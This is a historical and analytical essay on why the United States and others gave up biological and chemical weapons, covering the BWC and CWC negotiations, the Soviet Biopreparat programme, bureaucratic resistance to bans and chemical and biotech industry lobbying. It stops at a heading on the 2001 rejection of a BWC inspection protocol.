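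The spending figures in this table come from the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group.

| | Biological weapons | Lethal chemical weapons | Tear gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $36.4 million a year for the whole programme | No purchases planned for 1970 | $57 million in planned purchases for 1970, including the weapons that fire it |
| American use in war | None known | First World War | Vietnam, from 1965 |
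| Nixon's policy | Give up the weapons and keep only defensive research | Never use them first, but keep stocks for retaliation | Keep using it |

American troops had used 1,600 tons of tear gas in Vietnam in 18 months, and their commanders found it increasingly effective. It drove enemy soldiers out of bunkers that Americans would otherwise have had to storm. Many governments thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits gas and germ warfare, covered tear gas. The Nixon administration disagreed, and in July 1970 Henry Kissinger called the tear gas question the most complex issue involved in asking the Senate to approve the protocol.

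This contrast supports a narrower version of the timing claim. The US government gave up biological weapons, which its troops had never used, but defended tear gas, which they used in battle. It later gave up blinding lasers but kept laser rangefinders in much the same way. Tear gas was also far more useful in Vietnam than biological weapons would have been, so the comparison can't show whether the government defended it out of habit or because it was useful. The United States joined the Geneva Protocol only in 1975, after its troops had left Vietnam and President Gerald Ford had agreed to give up most wartime uses of tear gas.

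### From renunciation to a treaty

In July 1969, before Nixon had made a decision, Britain proposed a treaty banning the production, possession and use of biological weapons. The British draft had a procedure for investigating complaints but no inspections. The Soviet Union objected to treating biological weapons separately, and that September it proposed a single treaty on biological and chemical weapons, under which each state would police itself.

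American officials wrote that the United States could not detect violations of the British draft treaty on its own, and that accepting one treaty without verification would make it harder to refuse others. But they reasoned that if the country was going to stop making biological weapons anyway, the treaty would not make it less safe and might restrain others.

The Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to deal with biological weapons before chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and more than 100 countries signed it that year. They promised to destroy any biological weapons they had and not to develop, produce or stockpile more. Defensive work remained legal, and the convention provided no inspectors. Biotechnology companies helped shape later arguments about inspection.

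The American government had therefore chosen restraint more than two years before it signed the convention. The convention made that policy harder to reverse and extended it to other countries, but it can't be why the United States stopped.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention too, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that secretly worked on germ weapons. The network and the military's sites eventually employed tens of thousands of people between them.

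In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Wampler reports that Soviet officials suspected the United States had never stopped its biological weapons program. They had some reason to. In 1964 a retired American general had claimed that spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union could halt an invasion of Western Europe, and American defensive research could include work on attacks. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept 100 grams of anthrax and samples of other agents despite Nixon's order to destroy them.

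Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. The Senate hearings may have strengthened Soviet suspicions, but they cannot explain why the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, which already existed by then. The programme's scientists and officers also had laboratories, careers and budgets to lose if it ended, and secrecy protected them from the kind of public argument that had put pressure on Nixon.

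Under an inspection system, American inspectors might have found Biopreparat, and Soviet inspectors could have seen that the United States was closing its weapons plants. But biotechnology is hard to inspect. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that existing pharmaceutical plants could be adapted to make biological agents, and that a small quantity could infect hundreds of square miles. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in their "dead zone" for much the same reasons.

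Defensive research is another difficulty, because scientists who want to protect people against a new form of anthrax may have to make it first. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the Pentagon planned to engineer a potentially deadlier strain. Some American officials worried that such secret projects might breach the convention. That July the United States rejected a proposed system for checking compliance, partly because it doubted that the system would work and partly to protect its own defensive research.

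Scharre and Lamberth count the bans on biological and chemical weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, though they accept that some states have violated them. That is reasonable if success means that most countries have no such weapons. But in its first twenty years, the biological ban was much less successful at restraining the states that already had them. The United States had decided to give up its biological weapons before it joined, and the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover for a secret weapons program.

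The Soviet case therefore shows that the number of signatures can be a misleading measure of a ban's success. An institution that wants to keep a weapon may not bother to fight a ban that nobody can verify, because it can let the government sign and then continue its work.

### Why chemical weapons took longer

In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical weapons agent, including 13,000 tons of mustard gas of a type used in the First World War. The Pentagon wanted to keep a stockpile in case the Soviet Union used gas first. American troops could then respond with gas, so that Soviet troops would also have to fight in masks and protective suits.

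The American stockpile was not well suited to this job. If American divisions had shared their shells in Europe with their allies, each division would have had about five tons, but planners estimated that a division would need about eight tons a day. The National Security Council staff also doubted that a war in Europe in which both sides used gas would stay non-nuclear.

American intelligence believed that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war called for about a third of the warheads on short-range missiles and rockets to be chemical. Soviet troops also had better protective equipment and training than Western troops. If these estimates were right, the Soviet Union had invested in the doctrine and trained users that the American biological programme mostly lacked.

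An example with invented numbers shows why governments accepted a biological ban without inspections but waited for inspections before giving up chemical weapons. Suppose a chemical arsenal costs a state 2 units to maintain. It is worth 6 units if the state's rival also has one, because it deters an attack, and nothing if the rival has none. If both sides obey a ban, each saves 2 units and loses nothing.

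If the rival cheats, the state saves 2 units but loses a deterrent worth 6. It should accept the ban only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below one in three. Inspections can lower the chance enough. But American officials thought their biological weapons were worth very little even against a rival that had some, because other weapons could deter an attack. A state in that position saves its 2 units whether or not the rival cheats, so it needs inspectors less.

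### Destroying the stockpiles

By the 1980s most of the American stockpile was old. The United States had stopped making lethal chemical agents by 1969, and the stockpile it later declared was about the size officials had counted that year. The army wanted to replace it with binary weapons, which keep two safer chemicals apart until firing. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy the old munitions while buying the new ones.

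The end of the Cold War then removed the main reason for replacing the American stockpile. The United States had kept chemical weapons in case Soviet forces attacked NATO armies in Germany with gas, and by 1991 those forces were leaving central Europe. The United States stopped producing binary weapons in 1990, only three years after it started. Russia inherited an enormous stockpile and an economy in crisis, and other countries helped pay to destroy the weapons.

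The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It prohibits developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires members to declare and destroy their stocks. Unlike the biological treaty, it set up an international organisation whose inspectors watch the destruction and visit chemical plants. The chemical industry helped design those inspections.

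Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological weapons, partly because armies need so much of them. A division that uses eight tons a day needs large depots and factories, which are harder to hide than 100 kilograms of anthrax.

Russia declared roughly 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Together they held more than 90 percent of all declared stocks. Both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's original 2007 deadline for destroying them. Russia finished in 2017. The American destruction effort took more than 30 years, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, and cost roughly $40 billion.

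The last American chemical weapons, about 500 metric tons at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, took four years to destroy, according to the Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone*. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023), the convention's inspection body, confirmed that its members had destroyed all 72,304 metric tons they had declared.

Governments agreed to the ban despite the cost of destruction, which was far higher than anyone had expected. The United States would have had to deal with its ageing munitions anyway, and had begun doing so before it signed the convention. Under the treaty, it gave up the chance to replace them. American officials had already called their mustard gas "obsolete" in 1969, long before VOA applied the word to the whole stockpile, a description that suits a government that has just destroyed it.

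### Violations since

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could confirm only that members had destroyed the weapons they declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after Syria joined.

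Russia has also been accused of keeping secret stocks. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for a 2018 poisoning in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia denies both charges. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

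These violations are serious, but even if all the accusations are true, they are much smaller than what the Soviet army had planned for. A few assassinations and battlefield attacks don't require 40,000 tons of agent or missiles to deliver it. Destroying the stocks probably reduced Russia's ability to use chemical weapons in a large war, although a state with a modern chemical industry could rebuild some of that ability.

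### Which conditions could apply to other weapons

Some of the reasons for these late renunciations could apply to almost any weapon. Officials outside the programme had a chance to question its value, as they did in 1969. The weapons needed expensive renewal, so governments saved money by stopping. The threat that had justified the chemical arsenals faded before the superpowers agreed to destroy them.

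Other reasons for giving up these arsenals are less likely to apply to other kinds of weapons. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, so they did not need biological or chemical weapons to deter an attack or destroy a city. Unlike missiles or drones, biological weapons also act too slowly and unpredictably for most battles.

The most unusual condition is that the United States had kept its lethal chemical weapons mainly to retaliate against a chemical attack. The 1925 protocol and revulsion against gas after the First World War had made first use hard to defend, and American policy ruled it out. A state that keeps a weapon only to retaliate in kind no longer needs it once its rival has disarmed too. But most weapons are useful even if the enemy doesn't have them. Finland, for example, would want landmines to slow a Russian invasion even if Russia had none, so mutual disarmament would not remove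 its reason for keeping them.

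## Political records: how armed services and arms makers resist bans

President Nixon overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff when he gave up biological weapons in 1969. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, a much smaller part of the American military, had been more successful in resisting the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare. It helped keep the United States out of the agreement, even though American diplomats had pressed for it.

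### A small service fights for survival

By the end of the First World War, the US Chemical Warfare Service's arsenal at Edgewood, Maryland, was making 30 tons of mustard gas a day. Once the war ended, the gas was no longer needed, and perhaps the service wasn't either. According to *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith, 2010), the service's leader, Amos Fries, responded in September 1919 by gathering a few former chemical officers to run a publicity campaign. One organised veterans of the service to lobby Congress, another had connections in the chemical industry, and a third became a publisher.

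Supporters of chemical weapons argued that gas was humane because only 1,221 of the 70,552 American soldiers treated for gas injuries had died, less than 2%. But these hospital figures left out men who died on the battlefield. British interviews with German prisoners suggested that in some cases a quarter or more of gassed soldiers had died. Faith found an abridged version of the British report, dated February 1918, with Fries's name on it.

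The service also looked for peacetime uses for gas. It helped develop insecticides but failed to drive crows from farms or barnacles from boats. In 1924 its officers treated President Coolidge's cold by seating him in a chamber of dilute chlorine, and they later gave the same treatment to 23 senators and 146 members of the House. A controlled trial at the University of Minnesota found that patients recovered just as quickly without chlorine.

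Most of the resistance to a gas ban inside the military came from the branch that a ban might have made unnecessary. By contrast, Peyton March, the army's chief of staff, called gas warfare barbarous, and General John Pershing, who had commanded American forces in France, supported a ban. The navy's General Board also favoured prohibiting gas warfare "in every form and against every objective", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom's *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927), a campaign pamphlet.

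### Why the Senate accepted one gas ban and shelved the next

In 1922 the Senate had approved a treaty with a very similar ban on gas, but it never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. This table compares how the two agreements fared in the Senate. Most details of the preparations come from Bunn's *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (1969).

| | Washington treaty, 1922 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 |
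|---|---|---|
| Time from signing to the Senate debate | About seven weeks | Almost 18 months |
| Delegation | Included Elihu Root, a former senator | Included no senator |
| Preparation at home | A committee of prominent citizens and an effort to win public support | Very little |
| Result in the Senate | Approved 72–0 | Withdrawn without a vote |

Opponents used the extra time in 1925 and 1926 to campaign against the protocol. The American Chemical Society's council passed a resolution against it on 3 August 1925, less than seven weeks after the signing. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the wartime Chemical Warfare Service, and the society lobbied every senator. Bunn reports that the service also enlisted the chemical industry and two veterans' organisations, the American Legion and the Veterans of Foreign Wars.

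Legion members asked Coolidge to withdraw his support for the protocol because they did not want limits on how the country could fight, according to *Poison Gas*, a San Francisco newspaper report. Hamilton Fish, a congressman who had helped write the preamble to the Legion's constitution, claimed that 90% of its members would vote for the protocol. He offered no survey to support this, but the Legion's official position may not have reflected most veterans' views.

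James Wadsworth, who chaired the Senate's Military Affairs Committee, led the opposition in the December 1926 debate. He argued that governments would break the protocol in wartime and that gas was more humane than many other weapons. William Borah, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, withdrew the protocol, presumably because he did not have the votes.

Faith sees the campaign as evidence that a military organisation has only limited influence, because most Americans still hated gas afterwards. That may be right about public opinion, but opponents did not need a majority to block the treaty. The Senate had 96 members and approval required two-thirds of those voting, so 33 senators could defeat the protocol even if everyone voted.

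The service already existed in 1922, and Fries had been campaigning for more than two years by then, so its opposition can't explain the 1926 defeat without the long delay and the government's poor preparation. The money at stake was also modest, as the service's budget averaged only about $1.2 million a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s. A small organisation may fight harder than a large one if a ban threatens its existence.

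The service had good reason to worry. The army officer Frederic Brown, whose history Bunn cites, found that treaties against gas gave armed forces a ready excuse not to prepare for gas warfare. For Fries this meant fewer staff and less money, though supporters of a ban could see it as a benefit.

The 1927 pamphlet made an early version of the argument that weapons are easier to ban before industry invests in them. It warned that rejecting the protocol would encourage companies to put "huge masses of capital" into chemical weapons and give them a reason to want war. That did not happen, and the service's budget fell to $800,000 in 1934. Making gas was legal, but there was little demand for it without a war in prospect.

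### Nearly fifty years outside the protocol

The United States ratified the protocol in January 1975, half a century after signing it, but opponents were not fighting it that whole time. It remained in the Senate until President Truman withdrew it, along with other inactive treaties, after the Second World War. The United States was not a party to the ban during that war but followed its main rule. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas unless an enemy used it first. According to Bunn, the Joint Chiefs never recommended using gas against Japan, although their planners considered it.

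President Nixon sent the protocol back to the Senate in August 1970, and the next month the American Chemical Society reversed its 1925 resolution. A letter from the society's president, Alan Nixon (1973), shows that it later went further than the government and asked for ratification without an exception for tear gas and herbicides. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*, that exception caused the remaining delay because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would not accept it.

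President Ford broke the deadlock by promising to give up most wartime uses of tear gas and herbicides. Troops could still use tear gas to control rioting prisoners or rescue downed aircrews, for example. The Senate then approved the protocol unanimously. A later president could legally have widened the exceptions, although Ford's arms control director warned that doing so would have grave political consequences.

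### Defending a bomb that did not exist

Unlike Fries, who was defending a weapon that armies had already used, supporters of the hydrogen bomb fought for one that nobody yet knew how to build. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion, which can make it hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending an American monopoly that many people thought made up for the larger Soviet army. The monopoly had always been weaker than it looked. As late as 1947 the United States had no atomic bombs assembled and ready to use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

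In October 1949 a committee of senior scientists under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, also voted three to two against it. The programme's supporters included the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the commissioner Lewis Strauss, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, as well as the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs. President Truman sided with the supporters on 31 January 1950.

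At that point the hydrogen bomb had no factory, trained crew or workable design, only a small research effort at the Los Alamos laboratory. The design that eventually worked dates from 1951. The bomb's supporters were defending the value they expected it to have, and they feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. This closely matches the earlier example, in which a state refused a ban because it wanted to find out whether a weapon was worth 20 units or nothing.

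An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control, because neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. It describes an American debate that involved only a few people and stayed secret until late in the process. This secrecy made it hard for opponents to take their case to the public, as Fries had done.

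In 1952 another panel under Oppenheimer, made up of State Department consultants, urged the government not to carry out the first hydrogen bomb test. An agreement between both countries not to test would not have needed inspectors, because each could have detected a large explosion from a distance. But Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, describe Teller pressing for the test, which took place on 1 November, days before a presidential election.

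More people had a stake in the bomb by then. A second weapons laboratory had opened at Livermore, California, in September, and a large expedition was already at work in the Pacific. But the device the expedition tested was far too big for an aircraft to carry, so the armed forces still had no usable hydrogen bomb.

A halt to testing might have slowed the Soviet programme. The American test showed that a very powerful design was possible, and its fallout may have given Soviet scientists clues about how it worked. The Soviet Union tested a much weaker device in August 1953 and did not match the American design until November 1955. But Soviet scientists had begun work before the American test and might have succeeded anyway. *In any light*, Galison and Bernstein's study of the scientists' part in the decision, opens with a quotation expressing this doubt, that if the bomb was possible, scientists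 could delay it but not prevent it.

The decision shows that a weapon can have powerful defenders before anyone has invested much in it. It also supports the rival explanation, because those defenders expected the bomb to be extremely useful. They won even though they were at their weakest in 1949, when the responsible agency opposed a crash programme.

### Bureaucratic politics

Two American scholars developed the theory that best describes these disputes. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison argued that a government's decision may result from bargaining among officials who see the problem differently because they run different organisations, and that it is often not the choice of a single mind. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, developed the idea in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), arguing that organisations care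 most about their "essence", the work their members regard as central, but also want money and freedom to run their own affairs.

If this is right, the strongest resistance to a ban should come from the unit that depends on the weapon. Other units should care less, and may support the ban if they want the money for something else. A president should have to offer those who lose from the ban something in return for their approval. For example, in 1963 the Joint Chiefs supported a treaty against nuclear tests above ground on conditions that included continued testing underground.

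Several findings would count against the theory:

- An organisation supports a ban on the weapon at the centre of its work, with no compensation.
- Officials keep the same views when they move to an organisation with different interests.
- Presidents regularly impose bans without having to bargain.

The gas dispute fits the theory closely, since the specialists fought the ban while the navy and several senior generals favoured it. The dispute over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative also fits. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, in 1987 the White House wanted to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow more testing. The Joint Chiefs joined Democrats in defending the established meaning and insisted that the programme go through the Pentagon's normal reviews, which returned it to laboratory research.

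The services therefore helped protect a treaty against a weapons programme. They may have done so because missile defence could have taken money from the aircraft, ships and tanks they cared about more. The Heritage Foundation's *Why America's Military Services Balk at the Strategic Defense Initiative*, written to promote missile defences, urged the next president to order the chiefs to plan tests without regard to the treaty. Its advice implies that the programme's supporters saw the services as an obstacle.

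The hydrogen bomb is harder for the theory to explain. The Atomic Energy Commission stood to gain money and work from the bomb but voted against a crash programme. A defender of the theory could reply, perhaps correctly, that the new bomb would compete with atomic bombs for reactor time and scientists. But if the theory can explain both support and opposition after the event, neither is evidence for it. A fair test would identify each organisation's essence before looking at its position.

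The theory also explains who will resist a ban better than it explains who will win. The Chemical Warfare Service won its fight against the Geneva Protocol in 1926 with a tiny budget, while the far more powerful Joint Chiefs lost theirs over biological weapons in 1969. The president's effort seems to have made much of the difference. Coolidge did little for the Protocol, whereas Nixon wanted the credit for giving up biological weapons.

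### What votes on weapons show

Many members of Congress have their own reason to protect weapons because they represent places where people make them. Researchers test this by comparing members' votes with the defence money their states or districts received. They use statistics to separate the effect of the money from that of ideology, which they usually measure by members' votes on other subjects.

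A hypothetical example shows how ideology can make contracts appear to influence votes. Suppose 40 senators come from states with large contracts for a weapon, and 60 do not. Thirty of the 40 are conservatives, compared with 20 of the 60. In both groups, 90% of conservatives and 10% of liberals vote for the weapon. It then gets the votes of 70% of the senators from contract states and 37% of the others, even though the contracts changed no votes.

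Most research of this kind has found that ideology matters much more than local economic interests. James Lindsay reached that conclusion about the Strategic Defense Initiative in *Testing the Parochial Hypothesis* (1991), and Richard Fleisher's 1985 study of Senate votes on the B-1 bomber also found that ideology was the stronger influence.

Some scholars think these studies measure economic interests too narrowly. *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues* (2008) uses a sample of key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000 on military spending, intervention and foreign aid. It argues that voters have an economic stake in the wider aims of security policy as well as in contracts. For example, a region that exports goods but makes no weapons might gain from a policy that keeps foreign markets open. The article adds that the effect of ideology on these votes changed enormously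 over the period.

Defence money may also change politicians' ideology. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* describes a theory that politicians who begin by protecting local contracts come to support the military more generally. Suppose that, in the example above, ten of the 30 conservatives from contract states had become conservative because of defence money. The contracts would then have won the weapon eight votes, but a study that compared conservatives only with other conservatives would find no effect.

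Even a small effect can decide a close floor vote, such as the one that saved the Safeguard missile defence system in 1969. Members of Congress can also protect a programme in committee or in private talks with officials, where voters are less likely to notice and contractors may have more influence.

The B-1 bomber shows that other factors can outweigh lobbying by an armed service and a manufacturer. In the 1970s the Air Force and the plane's maker, Rockwell, held meetings at the Pentagon to match each member of Congress with the person most likely to win him over, whether a company lobbyist, an officer, a trade union leader or the president. President Carter still cancelled production in 1977. The following year the Senate voted 58 to 37 to take back $462 million meant for more of the aircraft, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 662*.

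Reagan revived the B-1 bomber in 1981. Lobbying had not stopped Carter from cancelling it, but tests of the prototypes had continued, so Reagan had an aircraft to revive. In July 1983 the Senate voted 68 to 30 to set aside an amendment that would have removed the B-1's funding and spent more on the stealth bomber (Voteview, 1983). Contractors may have helped to protect the B-1 after its revival, but a new president, a more conservative Senate and greater fear of the Soviet Union probably mattered too.

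### Lobbying for purchases and lobbying against treaties

None of the B-1 votes was about a ban. A senator who opposed the B-1 could vote for a different bomber, and its maker could hope for other contracts. A ban leaves fewer such alternatives, so contractors might fight it harder. But senators might be more willing to support a treaty than a cancellation, because a treaty limits rivals too. The studies of weapons spending can't show which effect is stronger.

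There is much less evidence of companies lobbying against treaties than of armed services doing so. A military service organised the 1926 campaign, one of the clearest examples, with manufacturers among its allies. In 1995, army lawyers made the best-documented attempt to narrow the ban on blinding lasers. Companies may leave the argument to the armed forces because national security is a more respectable reason to oppose a treaty than profit. They may also have little need to lobby if their government already opposes the ban.

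Spending on a weapons programme can win it allies even if nobody campaigns against a treaty. *Congress and Missile Defense* (2019) describes how members of Congress cut the research money available to the Strategic Defense Initiative's managers, who could use contracts to buy scientists' support, or at least the silence of those who might otherwise have questioned whether the system would work. A scientist who accepts such a contract can weaken the defence of the ABM Treaty without lobbying against it, because the government then hears from one fewer independent critic.

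## Negotiating records: how chemical and biotechnology companies shaped treaties

American chemists helped block the Geneva Protocol in 1926, but by 1997 the largest American chemical companies were asking the Senate to approve a much stricter ban on chemical weapons. That March, an industry executive said senators acted surprised whenever he visited to argue for the treaty, according to a report kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

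The chemical companies made medicines, pesticides and other civilian goods rather than chemical weapons, but sometimes used the same ingredients as poison gas. They had invested in factories, customers and secret processes for making these goods. Drug and biotechnology companies were in a similar position in the 1990s, when governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The drug and biotechnology companies resisted much of that plan, and the talks collapsed in 2001.

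### What chemical companies stood to lose and gain

Chemical companies had little to lose from the ban itself but possibly a good deal to lose from the inspections. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, earlier arms control treaties had mostly limited deployed weapons and hardly touched private industry. The new convention would send international inspectors, some from countries that competed with the United States, into commercial plants. Companies worried most about their trade secrets, and they also suspected that officials had underestimated the cost of complying.

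The office thought companies could manage the risk to their secrets because they could cover sensitive equipment before a visit, and because rivals already had many other ways to spy on them. It expected the extra paperwork to be minor for large firms but proportionately heavier for small ones.

Companies also stood to gain from the treaty. Buyers could turn some of their products into weapons, so supporting the treaty helped their reputation. The industry said American export controls were already the toughest in the world, so the treaty would mostly change the rules for foreign competitors. The office also expected the United States to eventually relax some controls on exports to other treaty members, and called this a strong incentive for the industry.

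The convention also restricts members' trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that staying out could cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. This penalty grows as more countries join. American exporters could have ignored a treaty among a few small countries, but 70 countries had ratified this one by the time Clinton spoke.

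The industry's estimates of how much trade it could lose kept changing. In late 1996 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade association, put the loss at up to $600 million a year in exports. By March 1997 it had cut the maximum to $227 million. Its president, Frederick Webber, then told senators that $500–600 million in trade, including imports, was at risk, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Even the highest figure was only about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports, so fear of lost trade alone probably can't explain its support for the treaty.

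### Two decades of technical advice

The CMA had about 190 members, which owned more than 90% of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Webber said the association had at first shared many of the worries of the treaty's critics. Over almost 20 years it advised Republican and Democratic administrations, joined drafting sessions and helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping. It then repeatedly tested the reporting forms and inspection procedures.

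Other countries ran trials too. In February 1992 Australia submitted a report on a trial inspection of a chemical plant to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the convention. Chemical companies from around the world had already backed a ban at a 1989 meeting with governments in Canberra. According to an article published by IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, support from industry and civil society was critical to many countries' decisions to ratify.

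Will Carpenter of the chemical company Monsanto, who led much of the American industry's work, said in 1989 that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber told the Senate in 1997 that negotiators had since solved the problem and that Carpenter was now comfortable with the text. Webber was lobbying for the treaty, but its final rules do contain several protections that companies had wanted.

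### The rules that resulted

Negotiators sorted chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how close each was to a weapon and how widely civilian industry used it. The American figures in this table are 1997 estimates from Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the convention.

| Chemicals | Who has to report | American plants or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct ingredients with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 |
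| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, above one ton for most chemicals | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters of more than 30 tons | About 100 |
| Other organic chemicals | Producers of more than 200 tons, or 30 tons if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

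Most companies in the last group only had to fill in a short form giving a plant's location and approximate output. Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries were exempt. Inspectors could not visit plants in this group for the first three years, and after that they could visit at most 20 a year in the United States. If they picked from 1,800 plants at random, each plant could expect a visit about once every 90 years.

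The lists determine what companies report, but the convention's ban covers any toxic chemical made or used as a weapon. The same chemical is allowed for industry, farming or medicine. The Syrian chlorine attacks broke the convention even though chlorine is on none of the lists. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet and lets companies keep selling ordinary products that could be misused.

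For routine inspections, the government and the inspectors' organisation sign an agreement for each plant that sets the rules. A member that suspects cheating can also demand a "challenge" inspection at any site in another member's territory. The host government then negotiates with the inspectors over which rooms, records and data they can see, an arrangement called managed access. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

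### The 1997 ratification debate

Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the convention and held a hearing in April 1997 on how it would affect business. He pointed out that the CMA represented fewer than 200 companies, while the convention would affect at least 3,000. He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that big companies cope with regulation better than small ones, which helps keep new competitors out.

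There is only weak evidence that large companies supported the convention partly because it would hurt their smaller rivals, a possible motive if Rumsfeld was right. A third of the CMA's members had annual sales below $100 million, and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members were mostly small businesses, also supported ratification. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* reports that a small-business federation said its members would not be affected. Biden said the inspection rules didn't cover the pipe company owned by one of Helms's witnesses.

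Other witnesses raised more serious objections. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company, feared that a competitor could copy the company's methods after seeing how it arranged and ran a production line. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, described a mock inspection at a rocket propellant plant. Samples taken outside the building revealed classified information about the propellant's ingredients and how the plant made it. Managed access inside the building would not have protected this information. A Commerce Department official replied that the Pentagon had developed procedures to limit what inspectors could learn from their instruments.

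The day before the hearing, the CMA's board signed a letter urging the Senate to approve the convention. The Senate did so on 24 April, by 74 votes to 26. The industry's contribution is hard to judge because senators had other reasons for their votes. Chuck Hagel, who questioned Webber at the hearing, said that national security mattered far more to him than commerce. But opponents such as the Heritage Foundation had called the treaty a burden on business, and that argument was harder to make when the businesses the treaty would regulate most heavily were asking for its approval. The convention now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026).

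### Why drug companies objected to biological inspections

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's trade association, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempted plants that made ordinary chemicals by biological processes. Separate talks, which began in 1995, aimed to add a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would let inspectors into such plants.

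Biotechnology plants are harder to inspect than chemical plants because a weapons maker needs only small quantities and can use ordinary drug-making equipment. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker 1998) estimates that a 50-litre fermenter could produce enough germs for a deadly arsenal within weeks. Even finding a toxin may not prove that a plant is making weapons, because a company making a vaccine against botulinum toxin first produces a large quantity of the active toxin and disables it only late in the process.

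PhRMA was worried about its members' confidential information, their reputations and the cost of new regulation. According to a summary kept by the Office of Justice Programs, it wanted inspectors to presume that companies were innocent. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe it has bred or engineered, and a competitor that obtained a few cells could grow more. Companies also had some reason to fear for their reputations. Bailey told the Senate that Russian officials who visited an American drug plant as part of an exchange then announced to the press that it was making biological weapons.

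An example with invented numbers shows why random visits worried innocent companies. Suppose countries declare 1,000 plants, two of which secretly make weapons, and inspectors visit 50 at random each year. They notice something wrong on 20% of visits to guilty plants and wrongly suspect 4% of the innocent plants they visit. They would catch a guilty plant about once in 50 years and wrongly suspect about two innocent ones every year.

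According to Seachrist's report in the trade publication BioWorld, industry officials also argued that visits announced in advance would catch nobody, because a weapons maker could flush its equipment with bleach before the inspectors arrived.

Supporters of the protocol thought that visits could hinder weapons programmes even if they never caught anyone. The Arms Control Association cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who said that a government would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If it had to declare the plant and risk a visit, it would move the work to a secret site, which is riskier and more complicated to run. The Soviet Union had used nominally civilian plants as cover. The United States and Japan replied that cheats were already far more likely to use secret sites, in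 which case visits to declared plants would change little.

The two sides also disagreed about who should be able to start a challenge inspection. PhRMA wanted three-quarters of the protocol's governing body to approve each one. In a council of 41, that would take 31 votes, so any 11 members could block an inspection by withholding theirs. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it, so 11 members can ensure that it happens.

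### The American rejection of July 2001

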